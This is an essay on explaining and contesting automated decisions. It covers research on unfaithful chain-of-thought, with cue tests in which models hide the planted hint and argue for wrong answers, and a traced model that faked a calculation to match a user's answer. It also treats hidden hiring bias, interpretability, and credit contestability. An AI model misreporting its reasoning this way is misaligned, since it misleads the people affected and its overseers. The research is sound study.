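A model can state its reasons after its answer or before it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give an example of the first. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found two parallel processes, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that it ended in 5.

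Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which talk about carrying the 1. A model that explains a loan refusal has presumably learned to do so from what people write about loan refusals, so its explanation may sound right even if it is not true of the case.

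Reasons that a model writes before its answer look more promising because they can influence the answer, but the model may not need them. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before answering. These steps often improve the answer, and developers train so-called reasoning models to write long ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. In other cases, a chain of thought contains a mistake, such as giving a triangle's longest side a length of 16, and then continues with the correct length of 13 without mentioning the mistake.

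Barez and colleagues suspect that the way these models are built is partly responsible. Many components work on a problem at the same time and may reach the same answer by several routes, but a text can follow only one. Most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

On Barez and colleagues' account, a faithful chain of thought has to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they are related. It doesn't have to report every computation. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. An incomplete explanation might leave out the effect of Ana's ethnic origin, and an unsound one might lead her to dispute a debt that made no difference.

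### Planting a cue

Researchers usually can't tell what influenced an answer, so they test for incompleteness by adding an influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Count how often the explanation mentions the cue.

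Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. They reordered the options in their prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position (B, for example). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues report that the explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

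Those models are long out of date, and they weren't trained to reason at length. In 2025 Anthropic ran the test, using six kinds of cue, on two models that had been trained to do so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in about 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are not evidence that an explanation is complete.

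Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, but the kind of cue mattered a lot:

| What the cue tells the model | Share of chains of thought that acknowledge it |
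|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

A stolen answer key appeared in the chains of thought much more often than an earlier answer did. People affected by a decision would most want to know about influences such as a previous refusal on file or a foreign-sounding name. These are probably more like the cues in the first two rows than like a stolen answer key, so they may be less likely to appear in a chain of thought.

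The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned cues 39% of the time in Anthropic's study, 59% in a study by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young thinks the rate rose because the new cues were more explicit, the standard for acknowledging them was looser, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Classifying Young's cases a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Omissions are common in these tests, but we can't conclude from them how often omissions would occur in a lender's system.

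An applicant who sees only the final answer may also miss relevant information, since many systems keep the chain of thought separate. Young searched both for words related to the cue and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 such cases, the chain of thought mentioned the cue and the answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. A matching word doesn't prove that the text presented the cue as a reason for the result, but a reviewer who has the logs will learn more than an applicant who has only the answer.

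Some researchers think the test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue, because the cue may work by changing the reasoning. In one example, a model reinterprets "electrical path" as a physical path that must be unobstructed, which lets it argue for the suggested answer. The written steps may therefore have led to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a cue may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. The paper looks for this bias by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning.

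This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning fake, but it wouldn't reassure Ana much. A loan officer might dislike an applicant's accent and so search her file until he finds a problem. The problem may be real, and he may base the refusal on it. But if he cites only that problem, he leaves out his dislike of her accent, which is what she would most want to know.

There is also evidence that stated reasons are informative on the whole. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help another model predict what the first will do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model studied, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Luo and colleagues found that explanations from two smaller models made predictions worse, but they had deliberately chosen questions on which a planted hint had changed the answer.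 The two findings are compatible, because explanations may be a decent guide to ordinary cases and a poor one when something improper has influenced the result, which is when people most need them.

### Hiring, loans and medicine

Real applications contain names, ages and addresses rather than planted cues. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. One was a 54-year-old man and the other a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description of their strengths. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. In its explanations, the model often cited the candidates' skills and ages, but it never cited gender in 100 trials of each version.

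GPT-3.5 is old, but newer work has found the same kind of problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automatically searches for factors that make a statistically significant difference to a model's hiring, loan and university admission decisions but are mostly missing from its reasoning. It found some in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that models can infer a candidate's race or gender from details such as which college they attended, and that the resulting bias doesn't show in the chain of thought. Instructing the models not to discriminate had worked in earlier, artificial tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details about the job.

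To detect a bias like this, somebody has to run the model on many applications and vary one detail at a time. A lender or a regulator could do that, but Ana couldn't.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. For each step of its reasoning, the model had to quote the part of the question it was relying on. When the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This doesn't by itself show that the models misreported their reasoning, because if four symptoms all point to the same illness, a doctor who used all four could still diagnose it with any one missing. A second test gave stronger evidence of misreporting. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time.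 Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

However, a version of Turpin and colleagues' trick with the position of the right answer had almost no effect on these models, so at least one old weakness may have faded.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 medical exam questions, found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than those of incorrect ones. A student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium will likewise get many questions right without examining the patient. People affected by a decision may also struggle to notice such problems. When Afolabi and colleagues asked people to rate the models' replies to medical questions from the public, five doctors saw clear differences in quality, but ten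 laypeople rated all three models about equally well.

### Following a computation inside the model

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, we could try to examine its computation instead. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through many layers of simple units called neurons. Reading individual neurons doesn't help much, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things.

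Lindsey and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million replacement units, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers call these units features, a word also used for the recorded facts that a credit model takes as input. An internal feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or high blood pressure, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, discard the weak connections, and group related features by hand. The resulting diagram shows a circuit, a chain of features leading from the prompt to the answer.

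The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

In one case, researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances. The trace showed that the patient's details had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned it. The pregnancy contributed most, followed by the blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the condition, including visual disturbances. Features for an alternative diagnosis,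 gallbladder and bile duct problems, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct problems.

The model had also written that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, so its stated reason agreed with the trace. The two disagreed in another case, where the researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and said they had got 4 themselves. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the 4.

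These were successes, but Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When they traced the model's response to a question about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, they couldn't tell whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another.

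Researchers have since worked on several of these limitations. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models. The original work took as given how the model moves information between words, a process called attention. In July 2025 the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for this research, published a way to include attention in the diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the work of grouping and labelling features, and *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process, from tracing to plain-language descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method for turning activations into readable text, which should make the activations far easier to understand, though someone still has to check that the text describes them accurately.

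### Could an agency hand over the trace?

If a public agency used a language model to decide disability benefit claims and refused one, a trace of the kind Lindsey and colleagues produced would be a poor explanation to send the claimant.

One obstacle is the time it takes a person to interpret a model's internal workings. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. Automation must have reduced this since, but a claimant's medical file can run to thousands of words. The agency would also need access to the model's internals, which it may not have if it rents a commercial model.

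A bigger problem is that tracing doesn't work on every prompt. The figure of a quarter comes from one model and a set of mostly short prompts, so we can't use it to estimate how often tracing would work on benefit claims. But even if it worked for half of them, the agency would have no such explanation to send the other claimants, and no claimant could know in advance whether they would get one.

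A trace can also be wrong or leave things out. The imitation never matches the original perfectly, and nobody can interpret the part that doesn't match. So the claimant's ethnic origin may have mattered even if the diagram shows no sign of it. A claimant also couldn't read the full diagram, so the agency would have to choose what to leave out, just as a lender chooses among true counterfactuals. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own published versions as subjective simplifications.

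Work on model internals may do more for claimants if auditors and developers use it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness* located the activation patterns that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them while the model ran. This typically reduced bias in hiring decisions to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%. A claimant would benefit from that without having to read anything, although they still wouldn't know why the agency refused their claim.

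### Holding the decision-maker to a stated reason

Peters argued that when people give a reason for a decision, they tend to stick to it later. A model's explanation does not constrain the model in this way, but Luo and colleagues found a way to make it do so. Their software identifies which facts the explanation cites, deletes all the others from the input, and has the model decide again without seeing its first answer. If the explanation for choosing a nurse never mentions gender, the software removes gender before the second decision. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between how much a fact influenced the answer and how often the explanation cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

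The method depends on a second language model sorting the facts correctly and on the new explanation citing the same facts as the old one. It also can't remove what a cited fact reveals indirectly. If the explanation mentions a candidate's degree, the name of the college may stay in and give a clue to the candidate's race.

An organisation can achieve something similar without any software by adopting the stated reason as its own. Suppose the lender tells Ana in writing that it refused her because her debts are 35% of her income, and promises to reconsider if that is wrong. She can check the figure against her bank statements. If it is wrong, the lender no longer has grounds for refusing her, whatever the language model computed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) takes a similar approach to auditing hiring systems. It checks whether a model's stated assessments of candidates are consistent with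 their résumés, and makes clear that this doesn't establish whether the assessments reflect the model's internal computation.

A commitment to one true reason may still not be enough. Ana's lender adds up her score, so an improvement in one feature can make up for another, but benefit agencies often apply several rules, any one of which can exclude an applicant. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States who have too many assets and also own a home they could live in. A language model correctly explained that their assets were over the limit. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would refuse them because of the home.

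Arunkumar tested 20 language models on refusals like this, where the rules show whether acting on an explanation could change the outcome. The share of explanations that passed this test ranged from 23% for the worst model to 99% for the best. The leading commercial models averaged only 84% when four or more independent reasons applied. The failed explanations usually gave true reasons, so checking whether the reasons were true didn't catch them. Asking for every rule that applied raised the share that passed by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open-weight models with the most room to improve.

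Arunkumar concludes that agencies should build these explanations from the rules themselves and name every reason, or at least say that there is more than one. This would save the family a wasted application. It would also strengthen the agency's commitment, since an agency that must give all its reasons at the start can't easily produce a new one when an applicant disproves the first.

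## What evidence would show that a decision was wrong?

If Ana's lender has committed itself in writing to one reason for refusing her, she can win by disproving it. Most lenders make no such commitment, so she needs to know what else would count against the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would oblige a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision, whether or not those standards are good. They focus on the decision-maker's own standards because few of these disputes reach a court. Most people have to persuade the organisation that refused them, and it will find an argument from its own principles harder to dismiss.

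### Wrong by which standard?

Ana's lender wants to lend to people who will repay. If she would have repaid, the refusal missed its aim, and Freiesleben and colleagues call it normatively incorrect. (The word refers to the lender's own aim, which need not be morally good.) But the lender has to rely on probabilities, and a decision can be right or wrong relative to those too. In symbols:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve if *y* = 1, where *y* is 1 for a person who would repay and 0 for one who wouldn't.
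- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and τ is the lender's threshold.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the file says about the person.

The actual decision can be epistemically incorrect because the model's estimate or the applicant's file is wrong. Luck can also make the normatively correct decision differ from the epistemically correct one. A lender may be justified in refusing an applicant with hopeless finances who then wins the lottery and would have repaid the loan. Or a lender may refuse a sound applicant because of a clerical error, and this baseless refusal may turn out well for the lender because the applicant then loses her job and could not have repaid.

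Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for overturning a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the person would really do | Relevant facts that the model never sees |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the person's true features warrant | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
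| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor that clashes with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for someone with similar features | A LIME slope that clashes with common sense |

If the file is accurate, an epistemically incorrect decision implies that some nearby decision is wrong, which implies that some nearby probability is wrong. The reverse implications don't hold, so evidence of a wrong decision or probability nearby doesn't settle whether Ana's own refusal was wrong.

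### Why a strange explanation proves little

Many scholars have hoped that explanations would expose wrong decisions. Selbst and Barocas gave the most detailed account of how this might work in 2018: a person compares the explanation with common sense and looks for a clash. Freiesleben and colleagues found a good example in a set of German credit data. A model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped. (They had let this model, a decision tree, grow without limit, and it was right only 68% of the time. Since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have worked slightly better.)

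Suppose two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, as common sense suggests. If the model approved one and rejected the other, one of those decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a small invented model. Each person has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates this probability as 2*x* for people with *x* below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* for everyone else.

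A model estimates that a person with a 20% chance of repaying a loan has a 40% chance, and the lender refuses them. It estimates that a person with a 26% chance has a 52% chance, and the lender approves them. The first person can fairly complain that the lender treated someone almost identical differently, but the refusal was correct and the mistake was approving the second person.

Even a perfect model would approve one applicant and refuse another who is nearly identical. With a threshold of 0.60, it approves someone whose probability is 0.601 and refuses someone whose probability is 0.599. Counterfactual methods search for people just across the threshold, so finding a very close one isn't by itself evidence that the decision was wrong.

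LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In the same invented model, the estimate falls as *x* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although the true probability rises. LIME would report a slope in the wrong direction for a person at 0.6, and the estimates there are bad (0.9 for someone whose true probability is 0.55). But every decision in that range is correct, because the estimates and the true probabilities are all above 0.5.

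The general proof assumes that more income never lowers the true probability and that LIME varies the features independently of one another. If the model is exactly right about everyone near the person, but LIME fits a line that falls with income, the line's average squared error must be at least the variance of its income term, because a curve that never falls gets closest to a falling line by staying flat. If the error is smaller than that, the model is wrong about someone nearby.

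An anchor can show that a model makes wrong decisions if the anchor's conditions overlap enough with those of a correct rule. Suppose that applicants with large savings ought to get a loan, and that an anchor guarantees refusal for 95% of the variants that meet some other conditions. If 8% of all the variants have large savings and also meet the anchor's conditions, the anchor's 5% of exceptions can't cover them all, so the model wrongly refuses some similar applicants. If an applicant has large savings herself, the rule about savings, if correct, would show that her own refusal was wrong, and she would hardly need the anchor. But she would have to prove the rule, and people are often mistaken about such rules. For example, many assume that a very high salary is enough to deserve a loan, but heavy debts can outweigh it.

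### A mistake in the file

Ana has better evidence than any of this. Her file lists her debt as €12,600, but that includes €3,600 for the loan she paid off in the spring. She owes €9,000, or 25% of her income. With the right ratio, her log-odds are −0.5 + 1.8 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, above the 0.60 cutoff for approval under the lender's own model.

Freiesleben and colleagues show that a lender's refusal is epistemically incorrect if the applicant can prove what her true features are, the model would decide differently based on them, and the model is epistemically correct. The lender can't easily deny the last condition without admitting that it shouldn't be using the model, so the condition is less demanding than it looks.

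A mistake has to be large enough to change the decision. If the file had overstated Ana's debts by only €1,800, her true ratio would be 30%, her probability of repaying would be 0.57, and she would still be refused. She can't tell from the file whether a mistake changed the decision, so somebody has to run the model again with the correct figure.

She also needs to see how the lender arrived at each figure. Huang and Grote point out that a wrong debt-to-income ratio can come from a faulty formula as well as from old records. Rounding rules can also affect the decision. Ana moved last year, and the lender rounds her time at the address up to 2 years. If it corrected her debts but rounded her time down to 1 year, her log-odds would be 0.4 and she would miss the threshold of 0.405. As long as the lender also rounded up for the past borrowers whose data it used to train the model, 2 is the correct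 entry.

### A hundred equally good models

Even with perfect data, the refusal might depend on which model the lender happened to use. Developers choose the type of model, how strongly to penalise complexity and which random numbers to start from. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Very simple methods leave less room for this. Logistic regression, for instance, normally gives the same weights from the same records, features and settings, so disagreement has to come from changing those.

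Suppose the lender's developers build 100 models by making equally defensible choices at random, and 35 of them approve Ana. Freiesleben and colleagues use such a split to estimate a minimum for the chance of error:

1. If approving Ana is epistemically correct, the 65 models that refuse her are wrong, so a model picked at random is wrong with a probability of 0.65.
2. If refusing her is correct, the 35 models that approve her are wrong, so the probability is 0.35.
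3. One of these must be true, so the probability of error is at least 0.35.

In general,

P(error) ≥ min{ P(approve), P(refuse) }

where the probabilities on the right are the shares of such models that approve and refuse the person. The minimum can't exceed 0.5, and it is zero when all the models agree. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, though, since 100 models trained on the same misleading records can all make the same mistake.

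The result assumes that Ana's data are correct and that the lender effectively picked its model at random, with no good reason to prefer it to the others. With only 100 models, the figure of 0.35 is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, and Freiesleben and colleagues note that such estimates tend to be too low.

A model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about Ana, before anyone knows what it decides. This doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. The split doesn't show whether refusing her is correct, and if it is, the lender picked one of the 65 models that get her right. Freiesleben and colleagues include multiplicity among the evidence that can warrant a reversal, which seems too strong. Multiplicity shows that Ana's result depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for someone to look at her application.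 But the lender could reply that most of its models refuse her.

The assumption that the data are correct also fails in her case, because all 100 models would use the wrong debt ratio. She should have the file corrected first and ask about other models only if the lender still refuses her.

If the lender builds these models, the reason they disagree matters. If all their estimates are close to 0.60, Ana is a borderline applicant whichever model the lender uses. If the estimates range from very low to very high, perhaps because the records contain few people like her, the lender should find out more about her before relying on any of them.

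A lender could also hide disagreement between models by varying only trivial choices. To prevent this, Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to sample at random from the plausible, high-performing models, without regard to the features of the person concerned. They acknowledge the burden of training many models that must all meet the same standards of fairness.

### Facts the model never sees

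A professor who accuses a student of cheating can look at the student's early drafts or handwritten notes and withdraw the accusation. A model with no input for drafts can't do this. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" if considering them would change the decision.

The lender's model has no input for whether Ana has repaid loans before. A letter from her old bank could therefore help her both by proving that the debt is gone and by showing that she paid it back. Suppose that 70% of people who have her three features and have already repaid a loan repay the next one. Refusing her would then be wrong given everything the lender now knows, even if its estimate was right for the three features alone.

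Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, as long as the predictions are the best possible both with and without the extra evidence. Anyone with the extra evidence could ignore it, so the best use of it can't be worse than not having it.

But that reasoning holds for a plain count of mistakes only if the threshold is 0.5. Suppose 100 applicants each seem to have a 62% chance of repaying. With a threshold of 0.60, the lender approves them all and is wrong about 38 of them on average. New evidence then shows that half have a 59% chance and half have a 65% chance. The lender refuses the first half and is now wrong about 47 people on average. There are fewer defaults, though, and using a threshold of 0.60 means counting a default as one and a half times as bad as turning away a good borrower.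 The lender is therefore still better off by its own standards. So more evidence can help the lender while causing more people to receive a wrong decision.

No model includes every fact an applicant might raise, so Ana would have to argue that hers matters enough. She would also choose which facts to raise, and she probably wouldn't volunteer that her employer is about to cut her hours. The argument for considering all the evidence applies to evidence against her too, so the lender can reasonably ask its own questions before it changes its decision.

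### Enough for a review, or enough to overturn

Evidence meets what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard if it is enough to start a review, and it meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Ana's bank letter meets the overturn standard once the lender has rerun its model. A split among 100 models or a plausible piece of overruling evidence should be enough to trigger a review.

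This distinction also gives explanations a larger role than Freiesleben and colleagues allow. Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals reveal discrimination, failures to generalise, and errors in data or computation. They conclude that showing people their files is a simpler way to reveal errors in data, as in Aisha's mortgage case. Counterfactuals work better when a model that is accurate overall fails to generalise to a particular person.

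In their example, a hospital uses a model to predict chronic fatigue. The model rates Yaojun as high risk, and a counterfactual shows that this is because he is vegan. Veganism is usually sensible to consider, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he now has a reason to think his case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

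The counterfactual shows Yaojun which of his circumstances to mention, but it doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong. His diagnosis then serves as overruling evidence. He needs to know a good deal about diet, iron and his own condition to connect the counterfactual to his diagnosis, and Huang and Grote doubt that most people could do this without help.

### Checking for discrimination

Some counterfactuals can justify a review almost on their own. Huang and Grote imagine that an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An explanation method that looks for the smallest change might report only the experience. They argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because race is an inadmissible reason even if some other change would have been smaller. That counterfactual is evidence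 that he was wronged, but it doesn't show that the model disadvantages his whole group, and similar results for every group wouldn't prove that he was treated fairly.

Ruling out discrimination requires checking combinations of protected features as well as single ones. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.3 too low for an interview, and that being white would add 0.2 and being a man would add another 0.2. Neither change alone would get her an interview, but both together would. With *n* protected features and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, so three features need 7 checks and five need 31. The number rises when features have more alternatives. For example, five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands need 29 checks.

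A computer can run thousands of checks on a typical scoring model in moments, so the growth in the number of combinations is a less serious problem than Huang and Grote suggest. It matters much more if an applicant has to try the combinations herself, so the employer or a regulator should run the checks. If the model simply adds up points, one check is enough, with every protected feature set to the value that earns the most points.

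None of these checks would help Ana, because her lender's model has no input for ethnic origin. The model could still disadvantage people of her origin if they move more often because landlords give them shorter leases. To show this, someone would have to compare results across many applicants. *Beyond Explanation* describes such a case, in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examined the output of iTutorGroup's hiring software and showed that it systematically filtered out applicants over 55. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

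### Letting people question the model

Since no single explanation suits everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting affected people query the model themselves a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same thing under the name of what-if access, and *Beyond Explanation* calls for a right to it that people could use before going to court. Ana might try these queries:

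| What Ana enters | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her file as it stands | 0.1 | 0.525 | Refuse |
| A debt ratio of 30% | 0.3 | 0.57 | Refuse |
| A debt ratio of 25% | 0.5 | 0.62 | Approve |
| 6 years at her address, with the debts on file | 0.5 | 0.62 | Approve |

A woman who was refused a loan can show that the decision was wrong if the model approves her application with a debt ratio of 25% and a letter from her bank confirms that figure. If the model also approves it with 6 years at her address, that doesn't show a mistake, because she hasn't lived there for 6 years. But it does show that she would have got the loan if she hadn't moved, and she may want to object to that.

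This approach prevents the lender from choosing which true explanation she sees, and lets her use what she knows about her own life. But she has to guess what to ask, and she could use all her queries on the wrong features. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a summary of the features that matter most on average, and access to case workers who have seen similar disputes. The case workers would probably be the largest expense.

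The limit on queries is meant to protect privacy, because someone who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information. But a limit does little to protect a simple model. The formula used to refuse Ana has four unknown numbers, the constant and three weights, so anyone who receives exact probabilities can work it out from four well-chosen queries. With a complex model, applicants could get around the limit by pooling their answers. A lender worried about this could reveal only whether it would approve or refuse, which discloses far less and is still enough for Ana.

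People might also use the answers to game the system. Huang and Grote worry that privileged people would find this easiest, which could make inequality worse. Contesting a decision offers little opportunity for gaming, since Ana has to prove that her debts are lower. The risk is greater for later applications. Someone who learns that a recent move lowers their score might put off reporting one.

The purpose of procedures partly determines how much access is worth paying for. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) describe an economic approach, which aims to minimise the total cost of wrong decisions and of the procedures that prevent them. It gives trivial decisions little scrutiny, although small mistakes add up when a model makes thousands of them. They contrast this with Ronald Dworkin's view that people have a moral right to a correct legal decision,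 even when society would be better off without it. The economic approach alone seems to justify a few automated queries about Ana's loan, because she needs the car to get to work.

### Who has to prove the mistake?

Huang and Grote leave it to the affected person to find errors in an individual decision. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise require people to prove their true features. This is reasonable for facts that Ana can document, such as a loan she has repaid, but she shouldn't be expected to build 100 models or search for discrimination in other people's applications, because only the lender has what she would need. It would be fairer if Ana had to show a serious possibility of error and the lender then had to show that its decision was sound.

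The legal cases in *Beyond Explanation* suggest that access to evidence may matter a lot. Among the 120 cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. This doesn't show that evidence caused the difference, since people with stronger cases may also be better at getting evidence. The way the cases were classified may also have exaggerated the difference. In borderline cases, *Beyond Explanation* counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with a good case.

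Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want the same thing. Ana wants the loan, and the lender wants customers who repay, so it should welcome evidence that she would. But a lender with more good applicants than money loses almost nothing by refusing her, and an agency that wrongly refuses a benefit saves money. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence or mediate when interests conflict.

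### When the rule itself is the problem

Suppose another applicant has an accurate file and similar debts, and the lender refuses her because she recently moved. She might say that nobody should lose a loan for moving house. If people who move often really do default more, her refusal is epistemically correct, and none of the evidence described so far will help her. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such objections out. They accept that people can dispute a decision-maker's principles, such as a school's rule against using AI in exams or how much risk of false accusations it accepts, but their definitions take those principles as given.

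Henin and Le Métayer's *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021) sets out a formal system in which people contest decisions by appealing to norms. Their tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) reports that Henin and Le Métayer argue in further work that explanations aren't enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, because decisions also have to be justifiable and contestable.

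Freiesleben and colleagues object that Algocate is hard to use because someone first has to write every norm in logical form and rank the strength of the possible arguments. A lender would have to decide in advance, for example, whether "we don't penalise people who move for work" outweighs "we refuse anyone below 0.60". This is a fair criticism of the software, but a lender can give its reasons for counting recent moves without formalising anything, and the applicant could then dispute them.

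An applicant might not succeed in contesting a decision if the lender alone judges whether its reasons are good enough. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that decisions must be justified in the eyes of the people who receive them. That can't mean that everyone has to be satisfied. Binns adds in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that decision-makers are accountable to people only if they owe them a justification and may face a sanction when it is inadequate. A regulator might sanction a private lender, but a single applicant could hardly do so.

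Sometimes the law rules out a sanction. *Beyond Explanation* includes six cases against online platforms in which the plaintiffs obtained full access to evidence about the algorithms. All six failed because a US statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability, so more evidence about the algorithms wouldn't have helped.

Huang and Grote treat an objection to a rule as a matter of justification, because it concerns everyone the model judges. The remedy usually concerns all of them too. If the lender stopped counting recent moves, it would have to refit its model, and some applicants it now approves would fall below the threshold. One refused applicant shouldn't be able to force that change through a private appeal, but she may be the first to notice that the rule is unfair, so the lender needs a way to pass her objection to someone with the authority to change the rule.

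A decision can be wrong even when the rule behind it is good. *Transparency as design publicity* points out that organisations can justify making some wrong predictions, because the information needed to avoid them may not exist, may cost too much, or may be wrong to collect. None of these reasons applies to the decision to refuse Ana, since the information existed, a bank letter would have supplied it, and she was willing to send one.

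## What records does a review of a decision need?

Ana can prove that she owes €9,000, not €12,600. But to find out whether the mistake is why the lender refused her a loan, someone has to rerun the model it used. By the time she complains, the lender may have retrained that model, changed its threshold and updated her file. A reviewer can then reconstruct the refusal only from an audit trail, the stored record of the data, model version, output and human actions behind a decision.

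A review of a decision like Ana's needs records of the inputs and their sources, the model's version and settings, the score, the threshold, any explanation the lender gave, and what each employee saw and did.

### What goes wrong when something is missing

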